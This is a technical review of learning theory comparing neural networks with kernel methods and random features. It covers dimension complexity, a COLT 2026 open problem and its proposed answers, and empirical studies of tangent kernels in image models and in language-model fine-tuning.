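Dimension complexity can be much smaller than the number of functions. Suppose there are 1,000 possible inputs, and function i is +1 on input i and −1 on the others. Place the inputs evenly around a circle. A straight line can cut off any one point from the rest, so three features (a constant and the two coordinates) represent all 1,000 functions. The chosen point and its neighbours differ by only 0.00002 in the direction that separates them, but dimension complexity does not depend on the size of this gap. A lower bound on dimension complexity holds for weights of any size, so it is stronger in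 one respect than the floor of Shi and colleagues, which applied only to weight vectors of limited length. For parities of d bits, the dimension complexity is exponential in d.

A class with low dimension complexity r is easy to learn under every distribution, because some choice of weights classifies every input correctly and a linear classifier needs a number of examples roughly proportional to r. Researchers dispute the converse, that any class gradient descent can learn under every distribution must have low dimension complexity.

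### From gradient descent to random features

*The Power of Random Features and the Limits of Distribution-Free Gradient Descent* (Karchmer and Malach, 2025) gives a partial answer. It proves that if T steps of mini-batch gradient descent on a network with p weights learn every function in a class under every input distribution, then most functions in the class are close to linear combinations of random features. "Most" refers to any chosen probability distribution over the class, called a prior. The number of random features is polynomial in T, p and 1/c, where c is the precision of the gradient. The algorithm rounds each gradient entry to a multiple of c, and each batch must contain at least order log(Tp)/c² examples.

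The theorem uses a weaker measure than dimension complexity, which Karchmer and Malach call average probabilistic dimension complexity.

| Measure | Features | Functions covered | Accuracy required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimension complexity | One fixed list | All | No mistakes on any input |
| Probabilistic dimension complexity | Random list, drawn without knowing the function or the input distribution | All | Average error at most ε under every input distribution |
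| Average probabilistic dimension complexity | The same, but the draw may use the prior | All but a share δ of the prior | Average error at most ε under every input distribution |

Each gradient entry is an average over a batch, so the proof treats it as an approximate answer to a statistical query. Training is then an algorithm that makes Tp queries with tolerance c/8.

Such an algorithm has difficulty distinguishing functions that are nearly uncorrelated. The statistical query dimension of a class is the largest number D such that, under some input distribution, the class contains D functions whose pairwise correlations are all at most 1/D. If the algorithm learns the class with Tp queries, then D is at most of order Tp/c².

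If D is small, functions drawn at random from the class tend to resemble one another. Karchmer and Malach prove this with tools from communication complexity, but a simple count conveys the idea. Take D = 10 and draw 11 functions from the prior. By the definition of D, at least one of their 55 pairwise correlations must exceed 1/11, so two random functions have a correlation above 1/11 with probability at least 1/55. One function, used as a feature to predict the other, therefore has a fair chance of doing slightly better than guessing. Applying the same count to any sizeable subset of the class shows that this holds for most functions.

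The last step is boosting, a method that combines many weak predictors into an accurate one. It repeatedly puts more weight on the inputs that the current combination gets wrong, then adds a feature that predicts better than guessing on the reweighted inputs. Karchmer and Malach calculate that about D²⁴ random features are enough, a number that is polynomial in D but far too large to be practical.

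The published proof does not justify this step. Its argument about weak predictors covers most functions under one input distribution at a time, and the exceptions may differ between distributions. Boosting needs weak predictors for the same function under a series of distributions that depend on that function.

The limit on precision is also essential. If c is below 1/(8b), where b is the batch size, the specialised networks can learn parities under every distribution, although random features cannot approximate most parities.

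Karchmer and Malach interpret their theorem as a limit on distribution-free learning, and as one explanation of why assumptions about the data matter so much in practice. On this view, random features can also learn most of what a network can learn under every distribution.

### The question posed at COLT 2026

The theorem allows exceptions and errors, so it does not bound ordinary dimension complexity. The Conference on Learning Theory (COLT) published that stronger question as an invited open problem by Feldman, Kamath and Srebro (2026), *Is the Power of Deep Learning over Linear Models Inherently Distribution Dependent?* It has two parts, and in both the learner must reach an expected error of at most some ε below 1/4 for every function in the class and every input distribution:

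- If a statistical query algorithm does this with q queries of tolerance τ, is the dimension complexity at most a constant times q/τ²?
- If stochastic gradient descent does this on a fully connected ReLU network with S weights in T steps, is the dimension complexity at most a constant times TS?

The reverse direction was known for statistical queries. *A General Characterization of the Statistical Query Complexity* (2016) reports that the statistical query complexity of learning is at most polynomial in the dimension complexity. The second part concerns "benign" networks, a category that excludes the specialised networks that learn parities.

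### A class that statistical queries can learn

Patel (2026) proved in *A Separation Between Distribution-Free SQ Learning and Dimension Complexity* that the answer to the first part is no. Each input is a list of m³ bits, divided into m known blocks of m² bits. A conjunction on a block requires some of the block's bits to be on and others to be off, and does not depend on the rest. Each function in the class has one conjunction per block, and its value is +1 if at least one of them holds.

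The lower bound uses a table of signs with a row for each function and a column for each input. If r features represent the class, the linear scores form a table with the same signs and rank at most r. Razborov and Sherstov proved in 2010 that, for one such table, every matrix with the same signs has rank at least 2^(cm) for some constant c > 0. Each row of their table corresponds to a bit string y, and the entry in column x records whether some block has no position where both x and y are on. For fixed y, this function of x is in Patel's class, because block i passes exactly when x is off at every position in the block that y marks.

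The learning algorithm first finds a weak predictor. If one label is clearly more common than the other, always predicting that label beats guessing. Otherwise the label is +1 about half the time, so at least one of the m conjunctions holds with probability at least 1/(3m). That conjunction never holds when the label is −1, so it agrees with the label with probability at least 1/2 + 1/(5m). A recent algorithm by Diakonikolas and colleagues finds a predictor almost as good as the best conjunction, even when no conjunction fits the labels exactly. Patel runs it on each block, keeps the best result and uses boosting to reduce the error to 1 per cent.

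Finding a near-optimal conjunction on N bits takes time about exp(N^(1/3)), up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. With N = m² this is exp(m^(2/3)), far below 2^(cm) for large m. The argument requires the blocks to be known, because running the same algorithm on all m³ bits at once would take time about exp(m), which is no better than the bound on dimension complexity.

### A network that learns the same class

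Barzilai addressed the second part of the question in October 2026 by showing that a two-layer ReLU network can learn Patel's class. The network has a separate group of J hidden neurons for each block, and its output is

F(x) = a₀ + the sum over blocks i and neurons j of aᵢⱼσ(wᵢⱼ·x̄ᵢ + bᵢⱼ),

where σ is the ReLU function and x̄ᵢ lists the m² bits of block i followed by their negations. Call these 2m² entries literals. Exactly half of them are on for any input.

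The first stage of training is a single gradient step on the hidden layer, computed from one batch. During this step, the algorithm adds Gaussian noise to each neuron's bias, drawn separately for each example. It then moves each weight and bias by 1 in the direction that lowers the loss, regardless of the gradient's size. The second stage freezes the hidden layer and trains only the output weights by stochastic gradient descent on fresh examples, which is a convex problem.

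The noise makes some neurons active on just a few examples in the batch. If such a neuron has a positive output weight and all the examples it is active on are labelled +1, the step raises its weight by 1 on every literal that is on in at least one of them and leaves its other weights unchanged. Apart from a small random term, the neuron then computes the ReLU of a constant minus the number of remaining literals that are on.

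Suppose a block has four bits and its conjunction requires bit 1 to be on and bit 3 to be off. The examples 1001 and 1100 both satisfy it. Only two literals are false in both examples, "bit 1 is off" and "bit 3 is on", and these are the two ways to violate the conjunction. A neuron active on just these two examples therefore counts violations.

With larger blocks, a few examples leave extra literals on the list, so the count may be positive even when the conjunction holds. Barzilai shows that a small set of examples can keep the count at or below a cutoff r on almost all inputs that satisfy the conjunction. Whenever the count exceeds r on too many of these inputs, adding one more example removes more than r literals from the list. Since there are only 2m² literals, fewer than 2m²/r examples are needed, which is at most 199 for m = 1,000 and r = 10,000.

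A polynomial of degree about √r, up to logarithmic factors, can separate inputs with no violations from inputs with between 1 and r violations. The network must be wide enough to contain a neuron for each necessary set of examples and to approximate this polynomial. Up to logarithmic factors, the logarithm of the width grows like m²/r for the sets and √r for the polynomial. Both equal m^(2/3) when r = m^(4/3).

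For every input distribution, the expected error is at most ε, and the number of weights times the number of examples is at most

exp(O(m^(2/3) log²(m/ε))).

The advantage over exact linear representation survives every input distribution, because the dimension complexity is at least 2^(cm), but it is smaller than the exponential gaps on favourable data. The logarithm of the dimension complexity grows roughly like L^1.5, where L is the logarithm of the resources needed for training, so the dimension complexity outgrows every fixed power of those resources, but only for very large problems. Even if all the unstated constants were 1, with ε = 0.1 the formula for those resources would fall below 2^m only at m ≈ 335 million, where an input has about 4 × 10²⁵ bits.

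### What an AI system had established

Before these answers appeared, VALG, a system of AI agents that formulates theorems, writes proofs and reviews them, had worked on both parts of the question (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026). It attempted nine subproblems from five COLT 2026 open problems and fully solved two, neither about dimension complexity. For Feldman and colleagues' question, it proved that the dimension is low in three cases, each with added assumptions.

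Its most complete result on gradient descent concerns two-layer ReLU networks without biases and classes in which opposite inputs always have opposite labels. If training reaches an error below 1/(2(n + 1)) under every distribution over n-bit inputs, the n bits are sufficient as features. The proof relies on the difference between such a network's outputs on x and −x being linear in x, and the sign of this linear function must match the label of x. The result is about what such networks can express, regardless of how they learn.

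VALG's second result allows networks of any fixed depth. It assumes that, with high probability over the starting weights, no neuron can switch on or off during training, which rules out feature learning. The network is then linear in a fixed list of products of weights, and VALG obtains a polynomial number of random features.

The theorem on statistical queries assumes that the algorithm's possible outputs, averaged over its internal randomness, span a space of polynomial dimension. Patel's result implies that this assumption fails for his algorithm, since otherwise his class would have low dimension complexity. VALG's theorems are therefore consistent with the negative answers but do not settle the question.

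### Why the 2025 and 2026 results are compatible

Karchmer and Malach concluded that distribution-free gradient descent learns little that random features cannot approximate, while Barzilai proved that such gradient descent learns a class with very high dimension complexity. Both results can hold because a class can be hard to represent exactly but easy to approximate.

If p features cannot represent a function, a standard result on convex sets gives at most p + 1 inputs on which every choice of weights makes at least one mistake. When these inputs are equally likely, the error is at least 1/(p + 1), which is only about one in a million for a million features. Karchmer and Malach cite a class of functions on n bits, found by Kamath and colleagues, whose dimension complexity is exponential in n^(1/4). Even so, about n⁴/ε random features approximate every function in the class with error ε.

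Barzilai's proof implies something similar for his own class. For a fixed input distribution, the features are built from a batch of unlabelled inputs drawn from it. Each small subset of the batch, paired with a block, determines a count of literals. Each feature is the product of an indicator that this count is at most r and a limited number of literals. There are about exp(m^(2/3)) features, up to logarithms in the exponent. For any given function in the class, with high probability some linear combination of these features approximates it. So a single feature map can approximate the functions in the class under one input distribution, but no map of that size represents all of them exactly on every input. For this class, the approximation does not depend on the unproved step in the 2025 argument.

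Dimension complexity limits a kernel's margin when all feature vectors have length one, though it does not directly limit a kernel with infinitely many features, such as the tangent kernel at infinite width. If a fixed kernel separated every function in the class with margin γ on all inputs, a random projection would compress its features to about m³/γ² dimensions without changing any signs. The dimension complexity is at least 2^(cm), so some function must have a margin of at most about m^1.5/2^(cm/2). For that function, the margin bound of Li and colleagues, which is of order 1/(γ²n) apart from depth, becomes informative only after about 2^(cm)/m³ examples if every input can occur. This holds for any kernel chosen before the data.

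### How natural the network is

Barzilai presents the result as a negative answer to the COLT question for a "natural" algorithm. The formal version of the question specifies a fully connected network and plain gradient descent. His setup differs from this in several ways, so the formal version remains open. He also asks whether ordinary stochastic gradient descent, without added noise, can achieve a comparable separation.

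The separate groups of neurons build the division into blocks into the network. The comparison with fixed features is still fair, because the bound on dimension complexity also covers features designed with full knowledge of the blocks. Convolutional networks also have built-in knowledge of which inputs belong together. But Patel's gap depends on processing m² bits at a time, and neither proof gives any reason to think that a fully connected network would find the blocks by itself.

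Two-stage training and added noise are common in theoretical work on feature learning, and practitioners use optimisers that follow the sign of the gradient. In Barzilai's network, the noise has the unusual function of assigning neurons to random subsets of the batch, and the enormous width ensures that the necessary subsets appear. The second stage then selects among them. This is closer to a random search through features built from the data than to gradual improvement of each feature. In the networks of Shi and colleagues, by contrast, the first gradient steps turn nearly all neurons towards the same useful direction.

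The labels are also unnecessary in the first stage. If the algorithm replaced every label in that batch with +1, the same useful neurons would appear and the rest of the proof would still work. Only the output layer needs the true labels. The proof therefore establishes an advantage for features that adapt to the inputs over features fixed in advance. The main criticism of the tangent kernel is that the labels cannot shape its features, but no distribution-free theorem yet shows an advantage that depends on labels shaping the features.

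## How real networks compare with their tangent kernels

Most theorems that separate networks from kernels concern tasks designed for that purpose. Researchers have also compared networks of ordinary size with their own tangent kernels on real images and text. Convolutional networks usually outperform their kernels once the training set is large, but the gap depends on the architecture, the learning rate, the amount of data and the labels. On some tasks the kernel performs better.

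### The empirical NTK

The bounds use the kernel of an infinitely wide network, whereas the empirical NTK is computed for a finite network at its current weights. For two inputs, it is the inner product of the gradients of the network's output with respect to its weights.

At initialisation, the empirical NTK depends on the architecture and the random starting weights, but not on any data. Training changes the weights, so the kernel then also depends on the training inputs and labels. Researchers call the empirical NTK at the end of training the after-kernel. It can be used in kernel regression like any other kernel, but its features come from the training data. A result about "the NTK" of a finite network is therefore hard to interpret without knowing when in training the kernel was computed.

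### How fast the error falls with more data

*Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran, 2022) compares learning curves instead of accuracies at one sample size, because a method that does better at one size can do worse at another. Over the range studied, test error fell roughly as n^(−β), where n is the sample size, so a larger β means that error falls faster as data are added.

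The experiment compared a small convolutional network with its empirical NTK at initialisation and its infinite-width kernel on telling dogs from horses in CIFAR-5m, a large set of synthetic images that resemble CIFAR-10. All three models were trained with the same optimiser and settings, and each was stopped at its best point. The 1/√m scaling was used so that the models would coincide at infinite width. The last column of the table is calculated from the exponent.

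| Model | Exponent β | Factor of extra data that halves the error |
|---|---|---|
| Network, 64 channels in the first layer | 0.307 | 10 |
| Network, 16 channels | 0.276 | 12 |
| Network, 1,024 channels | 0.279 | 12 |
| Network, 64 channels, learning rate 3 times higher | 0.333 | 8 |
| Network, 64 channels, learning rate 10 times lower | 0.262 | 14 |
| Infinite-width kernel | 0.213 | 26 |
| Empirical NTK at initialisation | 0.185 | 42 |

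The network still outperformed the kernel with full-batch gradient descent, without momentum and without early stopping. Lowering the learning rate moved the network's exponent closer to the kernel's, but the two still differed clearly even at a tenth of the original rate.

Vyas and colleagues then fixed the training set at 4,000 images and varied the width. As width increased, the empirical NTK's performance improved steadily towards that of the infinite-width kernel. The network overtook the infinite-width kernel at first, then got worse and fell back towards it. The decline was stronger in a second experiment, which trained a five-layer network with up to 4,096 channels on 1,000 images to tell whether a house number digit was odd or even. In both experiments, the network predicted best at a moderate width. The bound of Arora and colleagues cannot show this, because it holds only for widths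 at which the network already matches its kernel.

These were two-class tasks on small images, and each network was compared only with its own kernel, so a different kernel might have done better. The comparison also depends on the amount of data. In 2025, Göring and colleagues found that a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 had about the same learning curve as its tangent kernel up to roughly 10,000 examples. On synthetic staircase functions such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, in which each term multiplies the previous one by a new coordinate, networks outperformed the kernel after about 1,000 examples, and their error became orders of magnitude smaller.

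### The kernel keeps improving during training

When Vyas and colleagues trained a network on n images and then fitted its after-kernel (the tangent kernel at the end of training) to the same images, the kernel predicted almost as well as the network. The kernel predictor starts from zero rather than from the network's output, so it does not simply copy the trained function. The change in the kernel during training therefore accounts for the network's advantage over its initial kernel.

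They next measured how much data the kernel needs. They trained networks on between 500 and 1,024,000 images, extracted each after-kernel and fitted it to only 500 images. The error kept falling as the network's training set grew, across the whole range. No single after-kernel reproduced the network's learning curve. Kernels frozen after training on 16,000 and 64,000 images had learning-curve exponents of only 0.103 and 0.097, although the second kernel was more accurate than the first.

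Earlier studies had concluded that the empirical NTK changes quickly in the first few passes over the data and then much more slowly. Vyas and colleagues trained a network on 64,000 images, extracted its kernel at many points and fitted each version to the full training set. For about the first 140 batches, or half a pass, the kernel hardly improved, and the network behaved like its initial kernel. After that, the kernel's error followed a power law, falling by the same factor with every doubling of the training time, until the network's training error dropped below 5 per cent, which took 32 passes. On linear axes, the same data look like a burst followed by a plateau, which is how the earlier studies had read them.

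Like the 2026 reviews discussed earlier, *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) says that networks often operate far from the kernel limit, with a kernel that evolves towards the target function. It adds that this evolution helps most when the initial kernel is poorly aligned with the task.

### Ranking tasks by difficulty

A kernel that predicts a network's accuracy poorly may still predict which tasks will be hard for the network. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2021), in *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?*, tested this by keeping the images fixed and changing the labels. They measured how well a target function f suits a kernel by their alignment, the average of f(x)k(x, x′)f(x′) over pairs of inputs. For labels of ±1, the squared norm of f in the kernel's function space is at least one divided by the alignment. Low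 alignment therefore guarantees a large norm and a weak kernel bound, but the norm can also be large when alignment is high.

In the first experiment, CIFAR-10 images were labelled with the sign of one eigenfunction of the network's own empirical NTK at initialisation. A fully connected network, a small convolutional network (LeNet) and a residual network (ResNet-18) were each trained alongside their linearisations on a series of these tasks, using eigenfunctions with smaller and smaller eigenvalues. Both the networks and their linearisations lost accuracy as the eigenvalue fell, so the order of the eigenvalues matched the order of difficulty for the networks. The networks also took longer to train on eigenfunctions with smaller eigenvalues, and their weights moved further.

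But the linearised models were far more accurate. On the 400th eigenfunction, the linearised ResNet-18 reached 92.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 64.7 per cent for the network. The labels favour the kernel by construction, so this result can't be used to predict what happens on natural labels. It is still a counterexample to any general claim that training a network beats linearising it.

The second experiment used labels that depend on the sign of the input's component along a single direction. The alignment again predicted which directions convolutional networks learn easily, but here the networks were much more accurate than their linearisations. The alignment was far higher for some directions than for others, so the kernel of a convolutional network lacks the rotation symmetry behind the dᵏ limits, which apply to fully connected networks.

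Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues attributed both outcomes to changes in the kernel. During training, its alignment with the target grew much more than its alignment with any other eigenfunction. This helped the network fit its training labels quickly, but could help or hurt its accuracy on new images. When the target was the 400th eigenfunction, a linear model built on ResNet-18's kernel after training fitted the labels much faster than one built on the initial kernel, but reached a test accuracy of only 57.8 per cent. On the natural task of telling the first five CIFAR-10 classes from the other five, the same kind of change considerably improved the accuracy of some networks.

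On that natural task, the networks outperformed their linearisations mainly with larger training sets. With few examples, a network can fit the data without its weights changing much, so its linearisation stays accurate. This explains why kernels had done well in earlier comparisons on small datasets.

### Fully connected networks on images

On images, the networks that benefit from feature learning are mostly convolutional, while fully connected networks do worse with it. *Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks* (Petrini, Cagnetta and colleagues, 2022) compares the kernel and feature-learning regimes for fully connected networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. For the kernel regime, it uses the exact infinite-width tangent kernel. For the feature-learning regime, it averages networks of 1,000 neurons per layer over different starting weights, which closely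 approximates infinite width on these datasets. The networks that learned features had higher test error on all three datasets.

Petrini and colleagues attribute the networks' worse performance on images to sparsity. In the mean-field limit, a two-layer network that fits n examples with the smallest possible weights needs at most n distinct neurons, while the kernel predictor spreads its weight over all directions. The class of an image hardly changes when the image is slightly stretched or shifted, so a good classifier should be nearly constant along such deformations. This is difficult with few neurons, because each adds a kink to the function. On the image datasets, the predictions of the kernel-regime models did change less under small deformations.

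One analysis covers two-layer networks, with inputs spread evenly on a sphere and random targets that have no preferred direction. In 10 dimensions and for very smooth targets, the predicted squared error falls with the number of training examples n like n^(−2.2) in the kernel regime and like n^(−1.3) with feature learning. Ten times as much data therefore divides the error by about 170 in the kernel regime and about 20 with feature learning. For rough targets, the two rates are equal. The derivation is not fully rigorous, but simulations supported it.

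Whether feature learning or the kernel regime performs better depends on the target. If the target is random and has no preferred direction, aligning the neurons with particular directions doesn't help. Petrini and colleagues note that when the target depends on only one coordinate, a fully connected network that learns features outperforms its kernel. So the theorems about hidden directions are consistent with these measurements, but image labels may not depend on a few fixed directions in pixel space.

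Comparisons can also mislead when the two methods get unequal amounts of training. In *Kernel Reboot*, Mallak, Maalouf and colleagues (2026) fitted a fully connected network to the visible part of a flower photograph and used it to fill in a hole in the middle. The infinite-width kernel had a higher peak signal-to-noise ratio, a measure of pixel accuracy, at 20.2 decibels against the network's 17.1. However, the network was trained for only 1,000 steps, while the kernel formula describes unlimited training. The network's reconstruction still looked better, because it filled the hole with flower-like texture while the kernel produced a blur.

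### Strength and quality of feature learning

Göring and colleagues separate how much a network's features change from how much the change helps. They define the feature learning gap as the kernel's test error minus the network's at the same number of examples. They measure the strength of the change as one minus a similarity score between the tangent kernels before and after training.

As described in the first section, this strength did not distinguish true labels from shuffled ones for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. On the staircase functions, with a few thousand examples, it rose for true labels but not for shuffled ones. Multiplying the network's output by 100 removed this difference but barely changed the test error. A second measure, the number of directions in the last hidden layer needed to reproduce the network's output, also looked the same for true and shuffled labels. Strength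 is therefore a poor predictor of the gap. A network whose initial kernel already suits the task can predict well without changing its features much.

If features can change too little or too much, some intermediate amount of change should be best. Yeom, Ha and Lee (2026), in *Over-Alignment vs Over-Fitting*, found such an optimum in four image classifiers (VGG-19 and three residual networks) on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They multiplied the network's output by a constant c and divided the learning rate by c, so that a small c gives strong feature learning and a large c gives the kernel regime. They varied c and the learning rate together, ran three random seeds for each setting, and kept only settings where every run exceeded 99 per cent training accuracy.

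Accuracy peaked at an intermediate scale c in every case. For one network on CIFAR-100, reducing c from the usual value of 1 to 1/16 raised the best accuracy from 53.57 to 59.76 per cent. The usual scale therefore gave too little feature learning, but reducing c too far lowered accuracy again. Chizat and colleagues had only increased the scale, so they did not observe the drop at small c.

Tuning c also helped more when the images were harder. Yeom and colleagues used an image generator to produce ten classes of dogs, varying how many of the generator's input numbers were active. A poor choice of c reduced accuracy more with 128 active numbers than with 32. Holding training accuracy fixed makes the comparison fairer than fixing the number of steps, because networks with strong feature learning usually take longer to fit the data.

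They also proved an error bound with the same trade-off for a two-layer ReLU network on two Gaussian clusters. When the starting weights are tiny, the neurons first turn towards a direction set by the training sample and only then grow. If they turn too far, they pick up chance features of that sample. Yeom and colleagues call this over-alignment. If they barely turn, the network overfits in the same way as a kernel method. The proof requires training examples of the same class to point in similar directions and those of different classes to point in opposing ones, a much simpler structure than that of natural images.

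### In-context learning with fixed features

A language model can often infer a task from a few examples in its input, without any change to its weights. This ability is called in-context learning. In *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (November 2026), Turnbull and Simon showed that fixed features are enough for a simple version of it, though it seems to require specially learned ones.

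In their task, each input contains L example pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), where yᵢ is β·xᵢ plus noise, followed by one more x whose y the model has to predict. The vector β is the same throughout an input but changes between inputs. During training it comes from a fixed pool of T vectors, and the test uses new ones. Fully minimising the training error would require identifying which vector in the pool produced the examples, and that approach fails for a new β.

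Kernel regression learns the memorising solution one polynomial degree at a time. It first predicts with the average of the pool. It then learns a cubic function proportional to (y₁x₁ + … + y_Lx_L)·x, where x is the final input. The bracketed sum is a rough estimate of β, so this function works for any β, including those outside the pool. The kernel generalises to new vectors until it has enough data to learn the higher-degree terms specific to the pool, which takes much more data, and its error on new vectors then rises.

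Learning the cubic function takes about L²d²/2 training inputs, where d is the number of coordinates of each xᵢ. For L = 16 and d = 8, this is about 8,200. The whole input has 152 coordinates, and a general cubic function of that many unstructured coordinates would need roughly 152³/6, or 585,000. Fewer are needed here because all pairs in an input share the same β, which gives the useful combination of features extra variance. The kernel's features are fixed, but the input distribution makes this function easier to learn.

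Networks trained in the kernel regime showed the same pattern. With d = 3, L = 96 and a pool of only four carefully chosen vectors, such a network started to generalise after about a million inputs and had still not memorised the pool after a billion.

Turnbull and Simon also tested the theory on 12-layer transformers, which do learn features and are the architecture of language models. According to the theory, memorisation depends on how far the pool's higher-order statistics differ from those of a Gaussian distribution. With 256 vectors in the pool, removing its fourth-order deviation kept the transformer generalising throughout training, and reducing it delayed memorisation. Turnbull and Simon accept that feature learning does the task more efficiently. Their analysis covers only linear tasks with Gaussian inputs, which are much simpler than those that language models infer from text.

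### Fine-tuning a pretrained language model

A pretrained network often starts fine-tuning close to a solution, so its weights may need to move only a little, and a linear description is more likely to be accurate than in training from scratch. The relevant kernel is the empirical NTK at the pretrained weights, whose features depend on the pretraining data but not on the new labels.

Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) tested this in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* on RoBERTa-base, a language model trained to fill in missing words. They used 14 text classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per class, and drew five random training sets for each. The model received each text with a prompt. For example, a film review was followed by "It was" and a blank, and the model chose between "great" and "terrible". The table shows average test accuracy with 64 examples per class.

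| Task | Fine-tuning with gradient descent | Kernel at the pretrained weights |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 89.7% | 89.2% |
| Subjective or objective sentence (Subj) | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| Topic of news articles (AG News) | 86.8% | 85.6% |
| Whether one sentence implies another (SNLI) | 77.3% | 65.5% |
| Type of question (TREC) | 93.2% | 77.8% |

With both 16 and 64 examples per class, the kernel came within 10 per cent of fine-tuning on 10 of the 14 tasks. That does not prove that fine-tuning followed the kernel, so Malladi and colleagues also compared the fine-tuned model with its linearisation and measured how much the kernel had changed. By these criteria, 8 tasks showed kernel behaviour. The researchers chose the thresholds by hand, and the linearity threshold is lenient because a linearised model only has to recover half of the improvement from fine-tuning.

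Without a prompt, fine-tuning trains a new output layer, and the kernel then fell up to 16 points behind fine-tuning on some tasks, compared with 3 points when the same tasks had a prompt. Malladi and colleagues proved that fine-tuning follows a kernel if sufficiently wide pretrained networks could already solve the task through its prompt. Chizat and colleagues' condition for lazy training suggests why the prompt matters, since it depends on the distance from the starting outputs to the labels, which a good prompt shortens. The kernel did badly on TREC, whose prompt was just a colon, and on SNLI, whose prompt often produced ungrammatical sentences.

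The same view partly explains why LoRA works. LoRA is a method that trains only small low-rank additions to each weight matrix. Malladi and colleagues proved that, when fine-tuning follows the kernel, LoRA of high enough rank has almost the same kernel as full fine-tuning. Their experiments covered one model and small datasets. Their theory of the Adam optimiser applies only to early training, and they cite a result that no kernel describes later Adam training with large batches.

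In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) tried to make fine-tuning nearly linear by adding a penalty that pulls the weights back towards their pretrained values. They proved a bound on the distance between the fine-tuned model and its linearisation, and tested the penalty on RoBERTa-base with LoRA.

On CoLA, which asks whether sentences are grammatical, a penalty of strength 10 reduced the movement of the weights from 0.96 to 0.35 and the distance between the outputs of the model and its linearisation from 1.47 to 1.12. Accuracy stayed at about 79.6 per cent. On SST-2, the movement fell from 2.52 to 0.34, but the output distance fell only from 2.79 to 2.30, and weaker penalties increased it. At strength 50, accuracy dropped on both tasks. A penalty can keep the weights close to their starting values with little loss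 of accuracy, but the model still departs from its linearisation.

Rahimi Afzal and colleagues also used the kernel's condition number to predict performance before training. They calculated it by adding a small constant to the largest and smallest eigenvalues, then dividing the largest by the smallest. A lower condition number went with higher accuracy across tasks, but it was a much weaker predictor within a task. On Yelp reviews, the condition number ranged from 39 to 4,167 depending on which weights they trained, while accuracy stayed between 88.20 and 88.24 per cent. They attribute the mismatch to the added constant, which they had kept the same for every choice of weights.

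### Image models and the role of pretraining

Results for image models are similar. Malladi and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Wei, Hu and Steinhardt in which kernel regression at the pretrained weights came within 6 percentage points of fine-tuning on several image tasks. *LQF* (2020) found that plain linearisation of image models performed well below ordinary fine-tuning. On most datasets, training only the last layer did almost as well as training the whole linearised model.

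The gap between ordinary fine-tuning and fine-tuning within the linearised model depends on model size and on the new task. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023) found that ordinary fine-tuning was always more accurate on CLIP, a family of models trained to match images with captions, but that its lead shrank as the models grew. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) likewise reports that linearised fine-tuning came very close to ordinary fine-tuning in most cases. In *Tangent Model Composition for Ensembling and Continual Fine-tuning* (2023), linearised fine-tuning did worse when the new task differed strongly from the pretraining task, as when a model pretrained on ImageNet was fine-tuned on image collections that included sketches, paintings and quick drawings.

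The kernel description therefore fits fine-tuning better than training from scratch, at least when the model is large, the examples are few and the new task resembles the old one. This only partly supports the original kernel account, in which the kernel comes from random weights. A kernel computed at pretrained weights already reflects what the network learned in pretraining, so its success is partly due to feature learning.

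The bound of Arora and colleagues still has a natural counterpart for fine-tuning, provided none of the new examples appeared in pretraining. The label complexity would then be computed from the difference between the new labels and the pretrained model's predictions. However, this argument applies to the linearised model, and the measurements show that the fine-tuned model can differ from it.

*A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) proves that the tangent kernel of a sufficiently wide network containing transformer layers stays nearly constant during fine-tuning from pretrained weights.

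*Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks* (2025) analyses how pretraining shapes the kernel that the second stage uses. In linear networks with plentiful pretraining data, any amount of feature learning during pretraining improves the second stage, provided the two tasks are related. With limited pretraining data, very strong feature learning leaves a kernel with only a few useful directions, and performance on the new task suffers badly.

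## Bounds that follow the kernel through training

Vyas and colleagues found that a kernel extracted from a trained network predicts much better than the network's initial kernel. The bound of Arora and colleagues holds only for features that do not depend on the training labels, so recomputing y′H⁻¹y with the trained kernel does not give a valid bound.

### Why the trained kernel cannot simply replace the initial one

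Bhandarkar and Hanin calculated how one gradient step changes the kernels of a deep linear network, which has no nonlinear functions between its layers. Their kernel at layer ℓ compares the layer's outputs on two inputs. In an infinitely wide network with mean-field scaling, it starts as K, the matrix of inner products of the training inputs divided by the input dimension. A step of size η turns it into

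K + c(Ky)(Ky)′, with c = η²ℓ(ℓ + 1)(2ℓ + 1)/(6n²).

The step stretches the kernel in a direction that depends on the labels. The stretch is 385 times as strong in the tenth layer as in the first.

If two inputs of length one are 60 degrees apart and have opposite labels, then, ignoring the division by the input dimension, the label vector is an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue 1/2, so y′K⁻¹y is 4. With c = 3, the step raises the eigenvalue to 2, and the label complexity falls to 1. But kernel regression without a ridge penalty makes the same predictions with either kernel on every input, and Bhandarkar and Hanin prove that this holds for any labels. The label complexity therefore falls even for random labels, without any improvement in prediction, because the new kernel depends on the labels. A valid bound has to account for that dependence.

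### A kernel accumulated along the training path

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel*, use a kernel that covers the whole of training. Their loss path kernel compares two labelled examples z and z′ by the gradients of their losses with respect to the weights:

K_T(z, z′) = ∫ ∇ℓ(w(t), z)·∇ℓ(w(t), z′) dt, from t = 0 to T.

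When we train on the average training loss by gradient descent with infinitesimally small steps, the final loss on any example z equals its starting loss minus the average of K_T(z, zᵢ) over the training examples zᵢ. This holds exactly at any network width, however far the weights move.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the test loss exceeds the training loss by at most Γ + ε + 3√(ln(4n/δ)/2n). The main term is

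Γ = (2/n) × √(fall in training loss) × √(G₁ + … + Gₙ),

where Gᵢ is the squared length of example i's gradient, integrated over training. Losses must lie between 0 and 1, so the first square root is at most 1. Γ is small when the individual gradients shrink quickly. Noisy labels keep them large for longer.

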